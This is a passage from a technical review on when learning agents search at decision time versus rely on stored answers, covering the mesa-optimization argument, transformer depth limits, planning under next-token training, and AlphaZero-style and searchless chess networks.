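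Animals face a similar choice between habit and deliberation. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain has one system that stores the values of actions and another that computes them by searching through possible consequences. In their model, each system tracks the uncertainty of its estimates, and the less uncertain one controls the action. This accounts for a well-known finding in rats trained to press a lever for food. After moderate training, a rat presses less once the food has lost its appeal, but after extensive training it keeps pressing. According to the model, extensive training makes the stored value certain enough to take control, even though it is now out of date.

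Mehdi Keramati, Amir Dezfouli and Payam Piray added the cost of time in 2011. Let a₁ be the action that looks best according to the stored values, and a some other action. Finding out the true value of a helps only if it turns out to beat a₁. The agent should therefore search when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s,a_1)\big)\big]>\bar R\,\tau$$

Here Q(s,a) is the uncertain true value of the other action, and Q̂(s,a₁) is the stored estimate for the favourite. R̄ is the agent's average reward per second, and τ is the time the search takes. A matching formula covers the case where the favourite is worse than the runner-up.

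Suppose the favourite is worth 10 and the alternative is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12. Searching has an even chance of revealing a gain of 2, so it is worth 1 on average. If the agent usually earns 0.2 per second, a three-second search is worthwhile because the agent gives up only 0.6, but a ten-second search isn't, because it gives up 2. If the alternative were certainly worth 8, even a very quick search would waste time.

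Under this rule, a decision's stakes matter only relative to those of the other decisions the agent could be making in that time. Multiplying the payoffs of this one decision by ten makes the ten-second search worthwhile, but if the payoffs of every decision rose tenfold, R̄ would too, and the choice would stay the same.

The rule assumes that search reveals the true value, which it rarely does in a game like chess. It also requires an agent to estimate how reliable its stored answers are, and a trained network doesn't necessarily provide that estimate. Alsakka's results suggest that agreement among separately trained networks is a workable signal of reliability. When several chess networks all chose the same move, it matched the choice of the strong chess program Stockfish 94% of the time, compared with 37% when they all disagreed. An agent could act at once when its networks agree and search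 when they don't.

### When trying is better than predicting

Sometimes the facts needed to choose an action emerge only when someone tries it, so a stored rule can't use them. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, found a clear case in automated theorem proving. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its "grind" procedure tries to finish a proof automatically. When grind gets stuck, it splits the problem into cases, such as x = 0 and x ≠ 0. Depending on the split, grind may finish the proof quickly or create so much work that it runs out of time.

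Wang and colleagues reran grind at 4,120 such decisions, forcing it to take each available split in turn. Grind's own choice led to a timeout in 675 of them. In 97 of those 675, another split would have completed the proof. The comparison below covers only these 97.

Four rules for predicting the right split from features of the problem succeeded in 30% to 53% of the 97 decisions. Most of these rules were trained models. Picking an alternative at random succeeded in 57%. Trying alternatives in random order and stopping at the first that worked succeeded in about 96%, and took 1.6 trials on average.

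One of the trained models was good at telling successful splits from unsuccessful ones across the full set of decisions. But the 97 cases are by definition the ones grind's standard rule got wrong, and the models relied on similar information, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Whether a split will cause an explosion of work depends on what happens after it, which the features available beforehand don't capture, so more training examples of the same kind might not help much.

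Testing a choice is unusually easy here because grind can try a split on a throwaway copy of the problem and Lean can check whether the proof is complete. With a limit of 15 seconds per trial, testing the candidates rescued 90% of the 97 decisions and took 45 seconds on average, less than the 53 seconds that grind would have spent on its bad choice. A robot that has to test its options in the real world, or an adviser whose mistakes are discovered years later, couldn't use this method so freely.

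Even when trials took little compute, searching only after a stored rule failed worked better than searching every time. On 44 theorems, standard grind proved 39. A version that always tested its splits proved 42, because it rescued all five failures but lost two proofs that standard grind had found. In those two, the best split needed many further steps, and the short trials favoured another. Wang and colleagues proved all 44 by running standard grind first and testing alternatives only after it failed. Failure signalled that the stored rule was unreliable, so the procedure searched only on the five theorems that needed it.

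## Why training might produce search, and what can prevent it

A network with no search program attached can only acquire search through training. Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument that this will often happen. Put briefly, it runs:

1. Varied tasks call for many different answers.
2. A procedure for finding answers is shorter to describe than a table of them.
3. Training favours short descriptions.
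4. So training on varied tasks tends to produce search.

They offered this as theory and expected it to apply mainly to systems more advanced than those of 2019. The argument is only about whether a network will search, not whether it will search for something dangerous.

### Many tasks, many answers

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. Suppose training can apply P bits in total, and the environment consists of N different situations. Training can tune the network's stored answers, but it must spread that tuning over all N situations. It can also build a search procedure that applies x bits to whichever situation comes up. If building that procedure uses f(x) bits of training, the best amount of search is

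$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right]$$

The fraction is how much tuning each situation receives. The x isn't divided by N, because the network runs its search on one situation at a time.

Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and each situation gets 1,002.5 bits, almost all from tuning. With 100 situations, the best x is 50, which gives 125 bits per situation, compared with 100 from tuning alone. With 200 situations, all the training should go into search, which gives 100 bits per situation, twice what tuning alone would give.

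This result depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. Tic-tac-toe has thousands of positions, but a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. Dead-end filling likewise solves a wide range of mazes without comparing routes. N should therefore count the different answers a task requires, which may be far fewer than the situations it contains. Researchers have studied this effect directly by varying the number of training tasks. x is also limited, because a network can do only so much computation for each decision.

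Hubinger and colleagues suggest another reason training might produce search, one that doesn't depend on N. People often plan, so a network that learns to predict people may need some machinery for planning, which it could also use to choose its own outputs.

### Rules of the world and rules for acting

The second premise holds only if the rules of the world are simpler than the best rule for acting in it. A searching agent needs a world model and a way to score outcomes as well as a search procedure, and together these must be more compact than any other policy that acts well. The premise looks obvious when search is compared only with a table, because a list of every turn in one long maze can be longer than a program that solves any maze. NicholasKees and janus make the same point with a book of chess openings, which a much shorter search program could in principle reproduce.

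Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a world where the gap is enormous. Its state s is a number between 0 and 1, which is easiest to follow in binary. At each step the first digit after the point drops off and the rest move one place to the left. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1. It can do nothing (action 0), or pay a small cost to add 1 in the H-th place of the new number (action 1):

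$$f(s,0)=2s \bmod 1,\qquad f(s,1)=\big(2s+2^{-H}\big)\bmod 1$$

H is the horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter once the agent discounts later rewards.

When H = 4, the discount γ is 0.75 and the penalty for acting is about 0.21. At 0.10100 (0.625 in decimal), the fifth digit is 0. If the agent does nothing, the next number is 0.0100. If it acts, the next number is 0.0101, and the extra 1 reaches the front four steps after the decision, when its reward is worth 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. This is more than the penalty, so the agent should act. At 0.10101 (0.65625), the fifth digit is already 1. Adding another 1 would carry to the left and make the next number 0.0110. The reward would then arrive one step sooner, a gain of about 0.11, which is less than the penalty, so the agent should do nothing.

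The best action therefore changes at every multiple of 1/32, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into 32 strips. A horizon of H gives 2ᴴ⁺¹ strips, so a horizon of 20 gives more than two million, even though the rules of the world are still the two short formulas above. The best value function is a fractal, which is even more intricate.

Dong and colleagues prove that any policy made of straight pieces needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, even to earn 92% of the best possible reward. A network with a fixed number of layers can produce that many only if its width also grows exponentially. If the agent instead uses the rules to look k steps ahead and relies on stored values after that, those values need only 1/2ᵏ as many pieces, but trying every sequence of k actions takes about 2ᵏ times as long.

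The example supports the premise less than it first appears to. The best policy is a huge set of strips, but a short rule describes it: read digit H+1, and pay if it is 0. A network with about H layers could in principle find that digit by repeatedly doubling the number, without comparing any actions. So a good agent in this world has to compute a lot at decision time or store a great deal, but the computation needn't be search.

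Such gaps also appear in worlds not designed to have them. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds whose rules had at most four straight pieces for each action. In 8.6% of them, the best policy had more than 100 pieces. With a generator that favoured more jagged rules, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the worlds. In one such world, a standard model-free learner stayed well short of the best reward even with 16,384 neurons, but came close with three steps of look-ahead.

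*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a similar gap for a broad class of environments, using logic circuits in place of neural networks. In its experiments on simulated robot tasks, neural networks approximated the rules and rewards more accurately than they approximated the optimal values.

It is much less clear that the gap matters in practice. Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic environment in which a large enough network couldn't represent the best value function, but didn't find one. In the robot tasks they tried for this purpose, look-ahead sped up learning but gave no further improvement once the network had trained long enough.

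The best policy can also be simpler than any adequate world model. Dong and colleagues note that part of an environment may be arbitrarily hard to predict and yet have no effect on the reward, such as the traffic near a robot that sorts parcels beside a busy road. A world model could leave out the traffic too, so a thermostat is a stronger example. A thermostat's task depends on the room's temperature, and predicting that temperature would require facts about the weather, the windows and the people inside. The policy only needs to compare the current temperature with the target, so a preference for short descriptions would favour the stored rule.

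### Short descriptions and long networks

Training probably favors simplicity to some degree, because designers often penalize large weights or make parts of a network share weights, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without such measures. Hubinger and colleagues rely on all three reasons, but they also list reasons why the preference for simplicity might not lead to search.

A search program is short but slow, so pressure to answer quickly favours working out good rules in advance. "Risks from Learned Optimization" conjectures that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The way training sets the weights may also matter. Evolution selects DNA, which has to specify a whole brain in a comparatively short code, and that may favour compact general procedures. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so the network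 has no similar bottleneck.

NicholasKees and janus add an objection specific to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Each layer of a transformer normally has its own weights, so if a search has to evaluate positions at six successive stages, the network must learn an evaluator six times. A program could reuse a few lines of code in a loop, but the transformer's separate copies take up a large part of the network. A recurrent network runs the same weights repeatedly and needs to learn the evaluator only once.

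This matters because how short a description is depends on the language it is written in. In the binary world, a one-line program produces a policy with millions of strips, but a shallow network would need a vast number of neurons to express that policy. The premise is therefore more plausible for recurrent networks than for ordinary transformers.

### How much search fits in one forward pass

Even if search would be the best method, a network may not have enough layers to carry it out. When each step of a calculation depends on the result of the previous one, the number of steps can't exceed the network's serial depth.

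William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have made this limit precise for transformers, and *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their results. A standard transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ excludes graph connectivity, the problem of deciding which points in a network are joined by a path of links. A transformer can solve this problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

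A language model can also get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes input to the next forward pass, so the number of serial steps can grow with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that writes out its reasoning can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A recurrent network can take more serial steps by running its layers again before it answers.

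A transformer can do more in a single pass than its number of layers suggests, because it can work on many parts of a problem at once. Ye and colleagues studied a simplified transformer and proved that L layers can determine which points in a graph are connected, provided no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ links apart. The network starts with only the direct links, and each layer can join three known stretches of path end to end, so its reach grows from 1 link to 3, then 9, then 27. They also proved that 3ᴸ is the exact limit if no weights are negative. In experiments without that restriction, two-layer networks were more than 99% accurate on pairs of points within 9 links, and three-layer networks were equally reliable within 27. Both were unreliable at longer distances.

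A network can therefore follow a path of 27 links in three layers, but only if it has somewhere to store information about each point. In a graph problem, the input provides this space because it includes every point. A chess network's input is a single position, and the network has no room for a separate entry on each of the millions of positions that could follow within a few moves.

### When the training signal hides the plan

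A network capable of search may still fail to learn it. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem reachability. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it will find a search procedure only if the partly built versions along the way also reduce the error, and they may not.

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show the difficulty with a very small task. Several arms of linked points, all the same length, run outwards from a centre. The model receives the links in random order, the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the centre to the goal. An easy method is to trace the links backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into each point.

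Transformers trained on 200,000 examples fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs they were no more accurate than picking an arm at random, at about 50% with two arms and 20% with five. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, failed in the same way.

The cause is the normal way of training language models, in which the model predicts each token of the correct answer given all the earlier ones. Given the first point on the right arm, it can find each later point by looking up one link, and it learns this shortcut quickly. The shortcut doesn't help it find the first point, the only one that requires a plan. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first point, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

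The network can then learn how to plan only from the first point. To get that point right, it must put together l correct steps. If each step could be any of C candidate operations, there are Cˡ combinations, and only the fully correct one reduces the error. With ten candidates and five steps, there are 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions about how the learner proceeds, that learning from the first point alone takes exponential time.

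The same networks can learn the task if they are trained to write the path backwards, from goal to centre. Each point then follows from the last by one look-up, and even small models succeed. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the original failure to optimization under the next-token objective.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept the order of the path but trained models to predict several tokens ahead. On graphs with two arms, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. Multi-token prediction also raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a much harder problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

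Huang and colleagues prove why the extra prediction helps in a two-layer model. Predicting the goal as a later token gives the first layer its own training signal, from which it learns to attend to the goal. The second layer can then learn to find the point that leads to the goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly perfect results from a related change, in which the model learns to predict its own next internal state.

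The shortcut is only part of the explanation. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every point, so the previous token never determines the next. Ordinary next-token training made some progress on these trees, but training to predict further ahead still did better in most of their tests.

These models work out a path before they write it, which researchers usually describe as planning. But they do it by tracing a single chain back from the goal, which isn't search as defined here because they don't compare alternatives. The failure of next-token training is more striking because the model only had to learn something simpler than search.

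### Easy problems as stepping stones

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used less regular graphs, with links that run in one direction and paths that branch and merge. They trained a small transformer to name the next point on a path from a given start to a given goal. They had effectively unlimited training examples, so a shortage of data couldn't explain any failure.

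How far ahead a network learned to look depended heavily on the mix of training examples. Finding the goal in a random graph usually takes only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on such graphs did poorly when it needed five. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set in which every depth of look-ahead was equally common and simple heuristics didn't work. A network of the same design trained on this set was almost perfect at every depth up to 20, the most that the input could hold. A network trained only on depths up to 12 managed 13 and 14, but nothing deeper.

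They traced how the trained networks worked by changing activations and attention weights. For each point in the graph, the network keeps a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer merges overlapping sets, so the sets can double in size with each layer. This is close to the method in Ye and colleagues' proof. The network processes every part of the graph at once and then picks a next step that leads to the goal, so its method can more reasonably be called search than tracing a single chain can.

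The chance that an eight-layer network would train successfully became tiny as the graphs grew, and networks with more parameters didn't learn more reliably. Letting the model write out its exploration step by step reduced the number of layers it needed, but larger graphs remained difficult. The networks were very small, most of them only 16 numbers wide, and Saparov and colleagues left open whether much larger models, looped layers or a curriculum that starts with easy problems would do better.

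Easy examples help because each one rewards part of the method. A network that can look two steps ahead solves the two-step problems, and it can extend the same operation to three. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the easier examples by training each model at a single depth. They again used the graphs with equal arms and asked only for the first point. A small transformer learned to plan three steps ahead but not four. Fine-tuned versions of two far larger language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off.

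Models trained at depth five could also solve some problems at depths of up to eight, while models trained directly at six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. So the large models had enough layers to carry out the deeper plans, but training directly at those depths failed to find the method. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the path backwards, the models learned to solve 20-step problems in 20 training updates. This doesn't contradict the trouble Saparov and colleagues had with written steps, because a backward path in these graphs never reaches a fork.

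Training examples that are too hard can also teach a network a heuristic instead of a general method. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but got nearly every graph made of two separate chains wrong. They had learned to guess that two points are connected if both have many links. Training on connected points that are too far apart for the network to join up the paths between them encourages this heuristic, because guessing from the number of links can still give the right answer. After Ye and colleagues removed graphs with paths longer than nine links from the training data, networks of the same design learned to join up paths and handled the chains.

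Restricting training to very easy graphs didn't work either. A one-layer network can learn to follow paths of up to three links, but it failed on three-link paths when it had trained only on shorter ones. The best results came from training on paths up to the network's limit and none longer. The shape of the graphs matters too. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on separate chains.

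### Learning to search from rewards

All of these networks learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent may receive only a reward at the end, which seems an even weaker signal. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that this reward can be enough for a transformer to learn to search, at least in a simple setting.

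The agent explores a tree that it can't see in advance. Every point has either k branches or none, and the goal is at the end of one branch. At each step the agent sees where it is and whether it has reached a fork, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal.

The policy is a small transformer with two attention heads, components that pick out relevant parts of the agent's history. One head finds the branches the agent has already tried at its current position and makes it less likely to choose them again. The other detects dead ends and makes the agent more likely to go back. Together they carry out depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last fork with an untried branch, and continues from there.

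Training begins on trees with a single fork. The agent learns to back out of dead ends and try another branch, but its success rate still falls exponentially as trees get deeper. It then trains on trees two levels deep and learns to leave a fork once it has tried every branch. Yang and colleagues prove that after these two stages the agent finds the goal with a probability as close to 1 as desired, on trees of any depth up to a fixed maximum. In their experiments, agents trained this way on trees with three branches at each fork also succeeded on trees three and four levels deep.

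The proof needs strong assumptions. The goal must be equally likely to lie down any branch, the internal representations of places and actions must not overlap, and most entries in the attention weights are fixed at zero from the start. In the second stage, training changes only one of the four remaining sets of weights. Training on one level and then two provides the same kind of intermediate steps that helped the graph networks.

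The rules of the environment also push the agent towards depth-first search. An episode ends in failure if the agent repeats an action at the same point, so the agent can never return to a branch it left half explored. Depth-first search is therefore the only way to be sure of finding the goal. The theorem shows that a transformer can learn this procedure from rewards, but not that training would favour search if a good heuristic were available.

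Here the search runs over many steps in the environment, so serial depth isn't an obstacle. In each forward pass, the network applies a fixed rule to its history, which serves as its memory. A language model that explores options in writing could work similarly, but a network that has to answer in one pass could not.

Yang and colleagues also considered trees where some branches are more likely than others to lead to the goal. If later rewards count for less, the best policy tries the most likely branches first, and in their experiments the agent learned to do so. The search therefore relies partly on memory, because the agent learned this order in training and doesn't work it out again for each tree.

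## Game players trained to do without search

Board games are good for measuring how much search a network can learn to do without, because researchers can rate the same trained network with and without a search program. AlphaZero is the natural starting point because its training repeatedly turns the results of search into stored answers.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network begins with random weights. Training then repeats four steps:

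1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the network's move probabilities and its estimate of who will win.
2. It records how often the search tried each move, and who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts, and its estimate comes closer to the result.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

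The usual selection rule in tree search treats all untried moves alike. AlphaZero's rule favours moves to which the network gives a high probability P(s,a). Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give a formula equivalent to

$$Q(s,a)+\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}\,P(s,a)$$

where Q is again a move's average result, n_a is the number of times the search has tried move a, n is the total for all the moves, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but simulations through them average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. After 400 simulations, the search will have tried them about 99, 293 and 8 times. The training target is therefore roughly 25%, 73% and 2%. After training on it, the network will give the better move a higher probability in similar positions before any search begins.

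Each round is thus a distillation in which the network plus search is the teacher and the network alone is the student. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in much the same way, and notes that generating the games takes by far the most compute, typically hundreds of network evaluations per position.

If the student ever caught up with the teacher, AlphaZero could drop the search. It hasn't. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a chess tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. Each played in three ways, with these Elo ratings:

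| How the program chooses a move | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the network's most probable move | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Evaluates every legal move and plays the best | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| Runs a tree search of 400 simulations | 2,470 | 2,858 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 693 points for AlphaZero, which means that the version with search would score about 98% against the network alone. For Leela the gap is 566 points. These gaps remain partly because the network learns from the search, and a better network also makes the search better.

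### What search does for MuZero

MuZero, a later DeepMind program, runs a similar loop but learns its own world model instead of using the game's rules. The model predicts future rewards, values and moves, but not what the board or screen will look like.

MuZero uses search to compute its training targets, to pick moves during training (which determines the situations it learns from), and to pick moves after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated the effects of these uses in eight tasks: three video games, three simulated robot tasks, Sokoban, and Go on a 9×9 board. They scored each variant of MuZero on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for the full program.

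A variant that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and never searched to choose a move, reached a median of 46.7%. Using the full search only to compute targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to choose moves during training raised it to 66.7%. None of these variants searched after training, so an agent can benefit a good deal from searches it no longer runs. The 66.7% result is more surprising because that variant had no deep search to copy. It improved because better play led it into more useful situations.

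Hamrick and colleagues concluded that planning helps most during learning. Two-step planning did surprisingly well even in Go, and simple, shallow searches matched more complex ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks. Planning didn't help much in unfamiliar situations. It could make up for small changes in the environment if the world model was good enough, but not for large ones.

These medians come mostly from video games and robot control, where quick reactions may be enough. They are consistent with AlphaZero and Leela losing hundreds of rating points in chess when they play without search.

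### A transformer that copies Stockfish

AlphaZero's designers built its network to work inside a search, but Ruoss and colleagues asked how well a network could play chess if they trained it to play without one. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances of every legal move in about 530 million positions. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

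They then trained transformers on three different targets. An action-value network predicts Stockfish's estimate for a given move in a given position. A state-value network predicts the winning chances of the side to move. Behavioural cloning predicts only which move Stockfish rated best. Each kind of network chooses a move differently:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action values:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ \hat Q(s,a)\\
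\text{state values:}\quad & \arg\min_a\ \hat V\big(T(s,a)\big)\\
\text{behavioural cloning:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ P(a\mid s)
\end{aligned}$$

T(s,a) is the position after move a. The second line takes a minimum because the opponent moves next, and the player wants the opponent's chances to be as low as possible.

With labels from the same number of games, the action-value player was 235 Elo stronger than the state-value player and 492 Elo stronger than the cloned player. Most of its lead over the state-value player came from having about 30 times as many labels, one for each legal move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three players the same number of labels, the two value players were about equal, and both were still about 250 Elo stronger than the cloned player. Their main explanation for this remaining gap is that a best-move label leaves out Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves.

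The main models all predicted action values:

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Memorization can't explain the puzzle results, since only about 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But the largest model was 412 Elo points below its teacher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against it. Doubling the number of parameters from 136 to 270 million added only 40 points.

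The chess model trained by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site, but 2,299 against other programs there. To explain the gap, they suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings aren't really comparable. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

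### What the copy keeps and loses

Experienced players who reviewed the largest model's games found that it often sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage, sometimes correctly, so it had acquired a good deal of positional judgment. When it lost to other programs, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder.

The model also had trouble finishing games. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five. The model could switch between winning plans on successive moves without completing any of them, and it occasionally drew or lost as a result. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the model's top five moves all appeared to be winning. This means the rated player sometimes used a search program, though only in games it should already have won. The model also saw only the current position,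 so it couldn't tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw, and the researchers added a separate check for this.

The smallest model also played worse from unfamiliar starting positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, its rating against programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539. The rules for moving pieces are nearly the same, so a program that worked out the consequences of its moves from those rules should lose far fewer points.

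When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times longer to compute each label, a small model trained on those labels did no better, solving 83.3% of puzzles compared with 84.0% before. Among networks with equal numbers of parameters, accuracy peaked at 16 layers and was slightly lower at 32, even though a deeper network can perform more successive steps of calculation. The limit seems to lie in what these networks can learn from the labels, and the researchers leave open whether larger models would overcome it.

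### Scoring every legal move is a one-step search

All three players are usually called "searchless", though the two that use values do a one-step search at runtime. They generate every legal move, evaluate each and pick the best, using a loop that a programmer wrote. The state-value player also uses a world model, since it needs the rules to construct each next position. Only the cloned player is a purely amortized policy, because a single forward pass gives it the probabilities of all the moves.

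The comparison with cloning can't isolate the effect of this one-step search, because the labels differed too. The AlphaZero and Leela ratings are better evidence, since each program used the same training games for both methods. Evaluating every legal move raised AlphaZero's rating by 215 points over playing the most probable move, and Leela's by 126.

The method also takes more time than its name suggests. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests, Leela took about 117 milliseconds to evaluate the legal moves one after another. Its entire 400-simulation search took just as long and was rated 440 points higher. A more efficient implementation would evaluate the moves together but still do the arithmetic for all of them.

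Monroe and colleagues have since produced a stronger player that needs only one forward pass. Their design, Chessformer, represents each square separately and adjusts the connections between squares to suit the position, so it can link a rook's square to the squares the rook could reach. They trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with search.

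When it played its most probable move, this network rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for the 270-million-parameter transformer, and used about a 56th of the computation. When it evaluated every legal move, it rated 2,466. A convolutional network of similar size from the Leela project rated 2,096 in a single pass. So better amortization could still add a lot of strength, and a suitable architecture probably accounted for much of the gain.

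### Is a search the right thing to copy?

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues argued that copying a search is the wrong training goal for a player that will have to play without search. Visit counts reflect which moves a program rated highly when it could search again on its next turn. For example, a sacrifice might win only if the player finds five exact moves afterwards. A player with search can find them by searching again each turn, but a player without search may miss one and lose, so a quieter move might suit it better.

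Another problem is that the training positions come from games between players that search. A weaker player without search makes different mistakes and reaches different positions, so it may have had little training on the positions where it needs training most.

Their remedy was to let the released Chessformer network play against itself without search and to reward it for results. If v is the network's estimate of the score for the side to move, the advantage of a move from position s to position s′ is

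$$A(s,a)=\big(1-v(s')\big)-v(s)$$

If a player's expected score is 0.50 before a move and the opponent's is 0.40 after it, the advantage is 0.10, and training makes that move more likely. The method minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where π_base is the original network's policy, π_θ is the policy in training, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term imposes a large penalty if the new policy nearly abandons a move that the original considered promising. Without any such term, the policy collapsed onto one opening line, which took up 99.9% of its probability.

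After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. The best-rated version of the method gained only 16.6 Elo (±8.3) and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. That version was the best of many configurations, so the true gain is probably smaller. The argument against copying a search is sound in principle, but acting on it has so far improved play very little. Longer training might change that.

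The evidence that training positions matter is stronger. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo. They attribute the weaker play to the mismatch between puzzle positions and those that arise in the network's own games. Another possible cause is that every puzzle contains a winning tactic and most ordinary positions don't, so a network trained on puzzles may attack when it shouldn't.

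Self-play without search was also limited, mostly promoting moves that the network already ranked second or third. It fixed about 41% of the errors where the original network gave the correct move a probability above 30% but chose another, and none of the 390 errors where the correct move had less than 5%. Training can't reward a move that the policy never tries. Tree search is less restricted because its bonus for a neglected move keeps growing as the search visits other moves.

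### Where search still adds strength

Long forced sequences are difficult for a network that answers in one pass. The original Chessformer network solved 99.9% of checkmates in one move, 92.6% of those in three moves and 58.0% of those in five. Accuracy falls partly because longer solutions offer more chances to go wrong, but a search can check the opponent's replies instead of relying on an overall evaluation of the position.

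The strongest chess programs still search, even with networks that judge positions better. Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela program and found that Leela played more than 100 Elo better than with the older convolutional network, using search in both cases. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks later won three online computer tournaments in fields that included Stockfish.

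However, search depends on good judgment. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used language models to write new tree-search programs. In one set of tests, they attached these programs to small networks that had learned games by reinforcement learning, and matched each network with search against the same network without it.

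In Othello, searching with 100 simulations per move made no clear difference. The searching player scored 47.7%, compared with 93.3% at 800 simulations. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the searching player scored between 95% and 100% at every number of simulations tested. Yet it scored zero against a specialist Gomoku program, even at that program's easiest setting. The network often failed to recognize threats such as an open row of four, and searching with up to 1,600 simulations didn't make up for this. The same search scored up to 3.6% against the specialist program when it used evaluation rules that a language model had written to detect such threats.

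In chess, the network with search scored exactly 50% against the same network without search, at every budget from 100 to 1,600 simulations. Li and colleagues found that the network gave nearly the same value to most quiet moves, so the search kept returning the network's original choice and the games ended in draws by repetition.

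## Sokoban agents that learned to plan without being given a planner

Leela and the chess transformers either ran inside a search program or learned from the output of one. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents without a search program, a world model or an expert to copy. The agents observed a puzzle, chose a move and received rewards. The best of them still acted much like planners, and researchers have since worked out a good part of what happens inside networks of the same design.

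### Why Sokoban needs foresight

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The player also can't push two boxes at once. A box left in the mouth of a corridor can block the player from everything behind it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the player runs into the problem. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems.

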